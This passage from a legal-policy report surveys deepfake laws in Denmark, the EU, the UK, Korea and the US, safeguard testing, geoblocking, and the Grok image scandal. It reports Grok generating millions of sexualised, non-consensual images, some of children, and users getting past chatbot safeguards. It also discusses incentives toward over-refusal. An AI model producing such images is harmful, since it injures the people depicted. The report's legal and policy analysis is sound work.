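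The ruling on AB 2839 does not bind courts in other states, so a provider cannot treat *Kohls* as settling the law nationwide. The Future of Free Speech describes a patchwork of state measures on political deepfakes, and Kohls has challenged Minnesota's law in a separate case.

### Denmark's right over face and voice

The Danish proposal would protect everyone, not only politicians, at any time of year. Section 73a of the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission for review, would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as face or voice, with the public without that person's consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, and foreigners would have it too.

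Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported that day that the bill still needed parliament's approval. The bill may differ in detail from the earlier draft, which gave a starting date of 1 July 2026.

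The Danish draft mainly aims to get fakes taken down. A person could report an imitation to a platform as illegal content under the Digital Services Act without proving that it was defamatory or sexual. The draft exempts violations of Section 73a from the Copyright Act's criminal penalties, but Denmark's criminal code already punishes some deepfakes as identity theft. A user who asked a model for a realistic imitation and kept it private would not infringe the new right, which covers only sharing with the public.

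The draft exempts imitations that are mainly satire, parody or criticism of power, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Stampe said the courts would have to decide what counts as satire and conceded that this would be difficult. Someone had turned a photograph of her into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she said she found this deeply intrusive even if the clip carried a satire label. By contrast, according to a question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the Danish think tank Justitia warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of their position.

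Other critics object to using copyright law at all. Hugenholtz (2026) points out in *Deepfakes* that copyright rewards people for creating things, and people do not create their own faces. He argues that a person's likeness belongs under privacy law, where people can withdraw their consent at any time. Intellectual property is designed to be traded, so he expects intellectual property rights in a likeness to encourage a market in deepfakes, mostly benefiting celebrities and entertainment companies.

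That criticism applies better to a similar Dutch bill, which would let people license the right to their likeness. Hugenholtz himself notes that the general Danish right depends on strict consent, and that only the separate right for performers could be sold or licensed. The European Commission objected more broadly in February 2026, telling Denmark that protecting personal characteristics did not serve the purposes of intellectual property.

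Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that some experts see little added value in a new right, because privacy, data protection and criminal law already cover many deepfakes. But someone who reports content to a platform has to explain why it is illegal, and lack of consent is much easier to establish than defamation. This seems a good reason for the right, whichever statute contains it. A harder problem is that platforms would block the content only in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it.

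### Labels as an alternative to refusal

Labelling lets users have the video they asked for while telling viewers that it is artificial. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can read, and requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil work that is obviously artistic or satirical. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

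Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU law. It requires companies to tell users that a service uses generative AI, label the output, and clearly disclose realistic fakes. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that China also requires providers to identify AI-generated content. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. These labels supplement strict controls on political content, so labelling a forbidden video would not make it lawful.

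A label's legal effect also varies in other countries. In Korea, a label can make a campaign deepfake lawful 100 days before a vote but not 60 days before. France's general offence of sharing fakes without consent does not cover content that is obviously artificial or labelled as artificial. The European Commission told Denmark that a label required by the AI Act should not affect whether an imitation counts as a likeness, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026). A provider that labelled everything would satisfy many disclosure rules but would still need to refuse some requests.

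### A satirical video in Seoul and in California

Suppose that 60 days before an election, a user asks a model for a realistic video of a candidate boasting about taking bribes. The user says she will post it as satire.

In Seoul, the request falls within the 90-day period. The user could argue that she is commenting on the election, not campaigning, but the election commission's complaint over the prison-uniform images suggests the commission would disagree. Labelling the video would not help her, and she may commit the offence as soon as the model produces it. The provider should refuse the realistic version but could offer an obvious cartoon instead, since Article 82-8 covers only material that is hard to tell from reality.

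In California, AB 2839 would have allowed the video with a disclaimer, but the court has struck it down. An older state law covers the last 60 days before an election, but as enacted in 2019 it exempted satire and parody. State election law therefore gives the provider little reason to refuse. The candidate could still sue for defamation if viewers took the bribery claim as fact, though a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The provider could make the video and label it voluntarily, which would reduce the risk that viewers were misled.

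To apply both rules, the provider would need to know where the user is and when the next election is. Korea's by-elections make the date harder to determine, because the ban can begin in one constituency while the rest of the country has no election coming up.

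## Laws that place duties on AI providers

Most of the laws described so far punish people who make, share or keep an image, and leave AI companies to decide what their models refuse. In 2026 the EU and the UK both passed laws about the AI systems themselves.

The EU added its rule to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament and the member states agreed on the rule on 7 May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the work on it, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the new approach was needed because removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

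### What the EU ban covers

Regulation 2026/1744 added two points to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make CSAM as the 2011 directive defines it.

The European Union's recitals list the intimate parts for point (ba) as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban does not cover a partly nude picture that reveals none of these unless it shows sexually explicit activity. It would therefore not normally cover the three altered photographs described earlier, which show a colleague in underwear, in a bikini and without her headscarf. English law treats the underwear picture as intimate, so an image generator could comply with the EU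 ban and still give an English user an illegal image.

The depiction has to be credible, but it doesn't have to match the person's real appearance. Without that clarification, a provider could have argued that the nude body belonged to nobody, because a nudification tool makes up the body under the clothes.

Consent must come from the person shown and be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", wording that closely follows EU data protection law. Many services ask uploaders to tick a box declaring that they have permission, but this doesn't verify that the person shown consented.

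Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening an intimate photograph or replacing its background. The exemption is better read as not covering the insertion of a woman's face into an existing pornographic film, because it applies only to "manipulation" and a face swap also generates new material of a woman who was not in the film. The text doesn't say this explicitly, though. Read literally, it might exempt the face swap, since the film contains as much nudity as before. That literal reading would remove one of the oldest kinds of sexual deepfake from the ban, and providers of face-swapping software have an obvious interest in it.

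### Two ways for a provider to break the ban

Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations. The simpler one is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act determines that purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider that advertises an app as undressing anyone breaks the ban even if the app's terms of use forbid that use.

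The other situation concerns general systems, and three conditions must all be met. The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions must make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user must be able to get that output without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct observed or reported misuse.

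The regulation does not define "reproducible". Presumably a user must be able to get the result again by similar means, so a single chance output is not enough. It is less clear whether a result counts as reproducible if a request produces it once in a thousand tries, since a determined user can repeat the request a thousand times.

No court has applied these tests yet. The table gives the likeliest results for five imaginary systems.

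| System | Intended for prohibited material? | Foreseeable and reproducible? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advertised as undressing anyone in a photograph | Yes | Irrelevant | Banned |
| General image editor that undresses people on request and has no filters | No | Yes | Banned |
| The same editor with strong filters, whose provider fixes reported failures | No | Possibly, but safeguards are adequate | Allowed |
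| Virtual fitting room that once produced a nude by accident | No | No | Allowed |
| Model that produces nudes only after someone substantially retrains it | No | No | Original allowed; retrained version judged separately |

The last row matters most for open-weight models. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), a German guide to the ban, whoever removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the modified system. Koever also notes that if a general chatbot or generator breaks the rule, the ban applies to the part that produces the material. The provider could presumably switch off image editing and keep the rest of the chatbot.

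### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 of the EU regulation gives examples of safeguards that a provider "could include", beginning with "data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls". The recital names refusal training, but none of these measures is compulsory.

Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. A company that installs the best filter on the market but still sees frequent failures would have trouble meeting the second requirement. The state-of-the-art requirement becomes stricter as techniques improve, so a safeguard that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

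Refusal training probably won't satisfy this standard alone, because it generalises imperfectly. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritise training-data filtering, input and output classifiers and content moderation. It does not list refusal training among these priorities. A practical advantage of classifiers is that a provider can measure how often they fail and replace them without retraining the model.

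A provider has to plan for circumvention that is foreseeable and needs no significant technical modification, and has to correct misuse once someone observes or reports it, but the law doesn't require perfect safeguards. OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked, though Koever notes that users can get around those blocks. A company that ignored a report of a workaround for months would be in a much worse position than one that fixed the problem in a day.

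These rules leave much to judgement, and the fines are large. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance what "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" require. Against this, recital 14 of the regulation describes the ban as narrow, because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, made without consent, and requires only reasonable measures from providers of general systems. The loose wording can also be defended on practical grounds, because a law that prescribed particular filters would soon be out of date, and providers could comply with it while their systems still produced the images.

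The defence is convincing for abusive images, but it does little for people with lawful requests. Recital 12 expressly leaves room for artistic nudes, medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and nude pictures of people who do not exist. But the regulation does not require anyone to offer them, and a provider that blocks every nude risks no fine under these provisions. This gives companies a financial reason to err towards over-refusal, meaning the refusal of lawful and harmless requests.

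Lawmakers also moved quickly. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 was meant to simplify the AI Act and contained no such ban. The EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on it on 20 January 2026, more than three months before the deal on the ban. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, so providers had a little over four months to adapt to the exact wording. Parliament and the member states had little reason to spend another year deciding whether to allow apps that undress people without consent, but a few more months might have settled the wording on face swaps.

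The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. They explain how the two prohibitions apply and supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on the AI Act's other banned practices. The guidelines interpret the law but cannot create new duties or exemptions, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the law means. Still, national authorities will probably follow the final version closely. Until it is published, providers have to comply with the ban using draft guidance.

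### Users, regulators and fines

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Euronews was therefore only partly right to describe the ban as also aimed at users who create false intimate content of real people. A freelancer who sells fake nudes on commission is a deployer, but a man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for himself probably isn't, so prosecuting him would depend on national criminal law.

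Enforcement is split between national authorities and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and for AI embedded in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office must announce within four months whether it will.

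This division gives the harder cases to the national authorities. The European Commission supervises large AI companies that run their own models, and these companies have lawyers, an address and a reputation to protect. Small nudification sites that run somebody else's model fall to national bodies such as Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. That agency received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to a Tagesspiegel report that Koever cites, but those staff must also supervise compliance with the rest of the Act.

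The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, so victims do not have to wait for a regulator to act. However, a court order is of limited use if nobody can locate the company.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion. A nudification business that qualifies as small and takes in €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000, which it might accept as a business expense. An order to withdraw the tool would hurt the business more, but it might not be enforceable.

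### Small sites and the audit of European Parliament members

Most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began to apply, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). This does not prove that the sites are breaking the law, because their operators could claim to have added a consent check, but outsiders cannot verify such a claim.

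The best evidence on where the harm occurs comes from *Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 audit by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026). They used a custom Google search engine to look up the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or inappropriate candid pictures. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

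That headline number covers several quite different things:

- Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time.
- Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to the person's portrait or biography.
- Eleven had a findable page or forum request under their name, sometimes with unaltered pictures that someone could use as raw material.
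- Thirty-seven had leftover search records whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Some sites use politicians' names merely to attract visitors.
- Twenty-six had records from sites that had since gone offline, for instance because the authorities had seized the domain.

The categories overlap, since their counts add up to far more than 50. On the strictest count, the search found at least one fake sexual image online for about one in 35 women members. The true figure could well be higher, because a Google search of known websites misses private chats and anything Google has not indexed.

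The most useful finding for judging the new law is that nearly three times as many members appeared on gateway pages, which invite visitors to make a fake, as in fakes already online. Removal rules don't help at that stage, because there may be no fake to remove. A ban on the tool could help, but the gateway site may have a different operator and may generate nothing itself. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the ban to cover gateway sites too.

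The paper also argues that EU law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. This is a fair criticism of the existing platform rules. But the AI Act's ban formally applies to any provider that offers its system in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the remaining problem is enforcement. The paper proposes requiring the businesses that such sites depend on (app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars) to check whom they serve. It would also require search engines to remove every result for a domain that the authorities have seized.

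The Commission has taken a first step in this direction by sending questions to Apple, Google and Meta, including questions about Google's search engine. It says that app stores are often the main way users reach these apps and that search engines are another. Cutting off those routes will not stop someone who already knows a site's address, but it should reduce casual use, especially by teenagers, who made up many of the suspects in Korea.

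The complaint about offshore sites also leaves out general-purpose systems. Koever points out that X's chatbot Grok drew more public attention to sexual deepfakes in early 2026 than any obscure website had. Regulators can reach a company of X's size, and the second part of the EU test applies to Grok.

### The UK's Crime and Policing Act

The UK relies more on criminal law. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a model on a laptop as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. British companies can also be prosecuted for what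 they do abroad.

The section 72 offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. An ordinary image model isn't made to create abuse images, even if it could produce them, so a provider that merely has weak filters probably commits no offence. The section targets people who build or retrain models for abuse. Unlike the EU ban, it gives a mainstream company little reason to improve its refusals.

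Someone charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Websites that store users' files, which would include sites for sharing models, are not liable for a file they did not know about, provided they remove it promptly once they find out. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offence covers only tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs, while the other two also cover tools for making certain drawings.

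None of these three offences was in force when the Act became law. In late August 2026, the official text still marked them as "prospective" and gave no start date.

The other measures came from promises the government made while the bill was before Parliament. In December 2025 ministers announced an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools, aimed at the businesses behind them as well as the users. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, questioned whether the ban would cover general-purpose models that can do the same thing. Section 72 has the same gap. An offence that depends on what a tool is designed for suits an app sold for undressing people, but a chatbot with many uses needs a safeguard duty.

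The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services that host users' content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, and neither searches the web nor lets users share its output, can fall outside those duties. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under them. It chose to do this by giving ministers a power to amend the Act through regulations, so chatbot providers' duties depend on those regulations. The Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage is higher than under the EU ban.

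Sources differ on whether the Act's 48-hour rule for removing reported intimate images is in force yet. Shultz and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that newly enacted American and British rules "now require" removal within 48 hours. This is right for the US, where the duty began in May. In Britain, an enacted provision may not yet be in force, as with the delayed offences on image generators, so a provider should check the commencement date of each provision it relies on.

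### Testing whether a model refuses

A provider can confirm that its system refuses prohibited requests only by making such requests, and if the system does not refuse, the test may produce CSAM.

Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a provider's safeguards work. If a provider sends 3,000 prohibited requests and gets no prohibited image, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of tests), but only if its test requests resemble those of real users. Even then, if users made 100,000 attempts a month, as many as 100 could succeed. A provider that has to "demonstrably" prevent or reduce such output therefore needs to run large tests and needs permission to do so.

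As a partial substitute, a provider can stop each test before the system generates an image, which tests the request filter but not the output classifier. It can also test separately whether the model can make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. These methods measure parts of the system or estimate the risk, but they can't establish how often the whole system fails in practice.

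Recital 13 of the EU regulation addresses this problem through the "without right" defence for red-teaming mentioned earlier. This protection is limited, because the defence exists only where national law provides it, and a recital cannot change a member state's criminal code. The recital is chiefly useful for systems already on sale, because the AI Act does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market. Whether or not a system is on sale, a company with testers in several EU countries has to check each country's criminal law.

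Testing for intimate images of adults is easier than testing for CSAM, because adult volunteers can explicitly consent to the use of their own pictures and children cannot.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a technology testing defence, under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII. The defence would give an authorised company more certainty than an EU recital does. However, independent researchers and small developers may find it harder to get approval, and the defence would not protect unauthorised testers, even those with good motives.

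Section 72 has no defence for companies that test their own models. Its additional defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online safety work. Ordinary testing of a general model would rarely involve the section 72 offence, because the tester neither makes nor adapts a tool for abuse. The older offence of making an indecent pseudo-photograph is a greater risk. But a safety team that retrained a model to learn how easily an abuser could retrain it might well be "adapting" it under section 72, and would need the testing defence to cover that offence too.

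US federal law appears to have no equivalent. It gives a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy or report them, which might help an employee who came across one by accident. That defence does not cover a company that deliberately produces such images, even to test its own safeguards. The *Anderegg* ruling does not help either, because it protects only possession at home. The TAKE IT DOWN Act restricts testers less, because it does not punish private creation.

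EU law requires American providers that sell in Europe to show that their safeguards work against CSAM, but US law can make the most direct test a crime if their engineers run it in the United States. Providers could move the testing to a country with a clear legal defence, or give it to a body with legal authority to do it. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect methods, and a regulator could reasonably doubt whether those are enough to show that the safeguards work.

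## Deciding by location: geoblocking and the Grok case

A provider that wants to refuse a request in South Korea and grant it in Canada has to work out which country the user is in. It can only infer this, mostly from records kept for other reasons, such as billing.

### What a provider can tell about location

Every request to a hosted service comes with a network address, which the service needs to send a reply. Commercial databases match these addresses to countries, usually correctly. A provider may also have other signals of a user's location, but each can point to the wrong country even when the user is honest.

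| Signal | What it indicates | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to join the internet | Some employers and mobile operators route traffic through another country |
| Account country | Where the user claimed to live when signing up | People move without updating their accounts |
| Payment | The country of the bank or billing address | People who move often keep an old card, and free users may have none on file |
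| App store | The national store that supplied the app | It may be the store of a former home, and browser users have none |

The network address suggests where the user is now, while the other signals mostly suggest where the user lives. These differ for travellers, and both can matter in law. Suppose a Korean student in Toronto makes a sexual deepfake of an adult classmate and keeps it private. Canada's intimate-image offence does not cover this, but the student is still committing an offence under Article 14-2, because Korea's Criminal Act applies to Korean nationals abroad. A provider that relied only on the network address would apply the Canadian rule.

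Business customers are harder to locate. Many reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. If a photo app in Dublin passes on a request from a user in Seoul, the model's provider may see only an Irish server and an Irish bank account. The provider can require the app to report each user's country, but then it depends on the app's guess. A design team in London, Seoul and Sydney may also share one account and one set of files, so that a single image is subject to three countries' laws.

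None of these signals locates the person in the picture. A photograph's file may record where it was taken, but not where its subject lives. A rule that varies by country therefore has to depend on the user's location, and it needs a default for when the signals disagree.

### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also available on his social network, X. All users gained the ability to generate and edit images with Grok in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began replying to other people's photographs on X with requests to put the person in a bikini, and the Grok account posted the results publicly.

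Three groups measured what followed. For its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the Paris non-profit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that the Grok account produced between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, most of them women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in 11 days. Using AI assistance, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

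The CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images sexualised children. Each image in its sample stood for about 231 on X, so this estimate is based on roughly 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

These figures count sexualised images, whether or not they were illegal. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Many of the pictures showed swimwear or underwear, which some of the laws described earlier do not treat as intimate. But Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute, far too many for people to review each one. Its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services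 Act* (2026).

X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image tools on the Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Virginia says in its complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), though AI Forensics dates both blocks to 12 January. Both governments said that pornographic material was unacceptable, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A system that checked consent would not have answered this objection, which is based on decency. The Philippines became the third country to ban Grok, according to AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026). Rankin describes the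 Indonesian and Malaysian bans as temporary. While such a ban lasts, it also blocks people who use the chatbot for harmless purposes.

### The two rules of 14 January

X announced two rules on 14 January 2026. The first stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It applied to all users and, according to the wording quoted in CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026), "globally". The second was a geoblock that stopped users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

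Some news reports merged the restrictions on editing and generating images. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described the editing restriction as dependent on local law. By contrast, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that altered images were blocked worldwide and generated ones by jurisdiction.

The worldwide rule on editing is the one that protects private individuals, because anyone can take a photograph from a stranger's profile and edit it. Generating images from words alone works best for people whose faces the model learned in training, and most of them are famous. X in effect left these invented scenes of celebrities to local law.

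Both rules covered Grok on X. The quoted wording mentions neither the separate Grok app nor its website.

### What testers found afterwards

The Associated Press tried the tools on 15 January, the morning after the announcement. Kurtenbach reported that free users could still edit images with a button on X and through the separate app and website. Someone with a free account in California could also generate pictures of people in bikinis. Such pictures are probably not illegal in California, so this second result does not show that the geoblock failed.

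On 26 January, CBS News tested the editing tool on one of its reporters, who had consented. Using a device in the UK, CBS got Grok to produce images of the reporter in transparent swimwear, on X for verified users and in the free app. Grok did the same when the device appeared to be in Belgium or the United States. The worldwide rule should have stopped the edits on X wherever the user seemed to be, so a mistake about location can't explain the failure.

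Grok's reply to CBS News stated that it did not know who was in the photograph and therefore treated the edit as fiction. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the system works. But if Grok did apply that default, it should have treated not knowing the person as a reason to refuse the edit, since nobody had confirmed that person's consent.

The best evidence of improvement comes from AI Forensics. Minimal attire appeared in about half the images in its first sample, but in fewer than 10 percent by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before X's announcement, so it is weak evidence of the geoblock's effect and may reflect the limit to subscribers or safeguards that X had already switched on. AI Forensics also found that users could still make sexualised images of people with Grok on 20 January, and that the standalone service had produced far more explicit material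 than the account on X.

A new refusal rule does not remove images that users have already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

### The investigations as of 5 December 2026

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. In February it said that the Online Safety Act limited its power over images made by standalone chatbots and that its investigation did not include xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom then announced an audit in which its staff would test X and Grok with accounts and devices it controlled.

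Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found that unverified accounts could sometimes see age-restricted pornography. X fixed that problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

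The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, the same day as the CBS News test. The case concerns X's duty under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce the risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). A spokesperson told CBS News that the investigation covers Grok on X but not the standalone app, because the Act regulates only designated platforms.

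The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her commentary. She points out that X has filed three annual risk reports and none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have included it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could not omit a chatbot from its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product.

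California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI itself on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, giving it five days to report what it was doing. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the demands, including that xAI stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of sexually explicit images without consent. CalMatters (2026) reported that Bonta welcomed the geoblock but said its impact was unclear. No California lawsuit against xAI or settlement with it had become public by 5 December.

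On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both suits rely on consumer protection law. Virginia's partly concerns the January announcement, which the state calls "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images through the app and website. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The states also allege that Grok can still produce such images, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

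The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. AI Forensics says nobody needed to get around a safeguard, because simple requests had been enough. The courts have not yet ruled on any of this. But the Virginia claim gives other providers a reason to be careful, because a company that announces a geoblock can be sued over whether the announcement was true, even in a state where the images themselves are legal.

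Neither the British nor the European case covers the standalone service, where AI Forensics found the most explicit material. The EU's new ban on certain AI systems and the UK's planned chatbot duties address that gap.

### Who decides where an image is illegal

X's statement did not name the jurisdictions covered by its geoblock, which left X to choose them and made its choices hard for outsiders to check. Even a careful lawyer would find those choices difficult. In England on 14 January 2026, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but the creation offence would not take effect for another three weeks, and it was arguable whether a bikini picture counted as intimate. A company could honestly have decided either way on whether "it's illegal" there.

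In the United States, a provider would also have to decide whether to set its policy by country or by state, since states such as Florida go further than federal law. To follow state law, it would need to know which state each user is in, and network addresses identify a user's state less reliably than their country.

A company also has a commercial reason to read foreign law narrowly, because users in every country on its geoblocking list lose a function. If the company published the list and the law it relied on for each country, regulators and victims' groups could at least challenge it.

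Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) objects more broadly that the geoblock allows abusive images anywhere the law has not yet banned them. For pictures of invented adults, a good answer is that adults in one country should not have to live under another's rules. That answer is much weaker when the picture shows a real woman who did not agree to it, because she has the same reason to object whether or not the country has a deepfake law.

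### When the victim and the user are in different countries

One of Grok's images showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. If Sweden had been on X's list, the geoblock would have stopped a user in Stockholm from generating that image, but not a user in a country where X considered it lawful. Busch's own location would have made no difference. Only the worldwide rule could have stopped both users, and only if they had started from a photograph of her.

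The regulator in the country of the person shown might still get the picture hidden from viewers there. Ofcom describes its role this way in its notice opening the X case, reposted in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, which says platforms can protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the content. This works for viewers who would rather not see illegal material, but it works badly for the person shown, whose relatives, employer or former classmates may live abroad.

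Ofcom also treats geoblocking as a way for a service to comply. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says services that block UK users may no longer be in breach, though they could easily become available again (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests allowing Ofcom to seek court orders against such services in advance. That would make a block harder to reverse, but it would not protect people outside the UK.

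### How far courts have let national rules reach

Whether a victim can get more than a local block depends on how far one country's order can reach. Courts have faced that question since 2000, mainly over material that users had already published.

In *LICRA v. Yahoo*, a French anti-racism group and a French student group sued Yahoo because its American auction site showed Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law forbade displaying. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. The Paris court appointed three experts, who estimated that network addresses would identify about 70 percent of users in France, and that asking the others to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90 percent. In November 2000 the court gave Yahoo three months to block French users, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day it was late.

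The judge had accepted a filter that would miss about one user in ten. Yahoo then banned most of the items from its auctions everywhere, which the court had not required. It also asked American courts to declare the French order unenforceable. A trial judge agreed, on free-speech grounds, but a federal appeals court threw out the case in 2006 without deciding the free-speech question.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the question twice in autumn 2019. *Google v. CNIL* concerned people's right to have search engines remove certain links about them. France's data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing links only from its European sites. The court held that EU law requires removal across the EU, not worldwide. Google also had to prevent searchers in the EU from reaching the links through its other sites, or at least "seriously discourage" them. An imperfect location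 check can meet that standard too. But the court added that EU law does not prohibit a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

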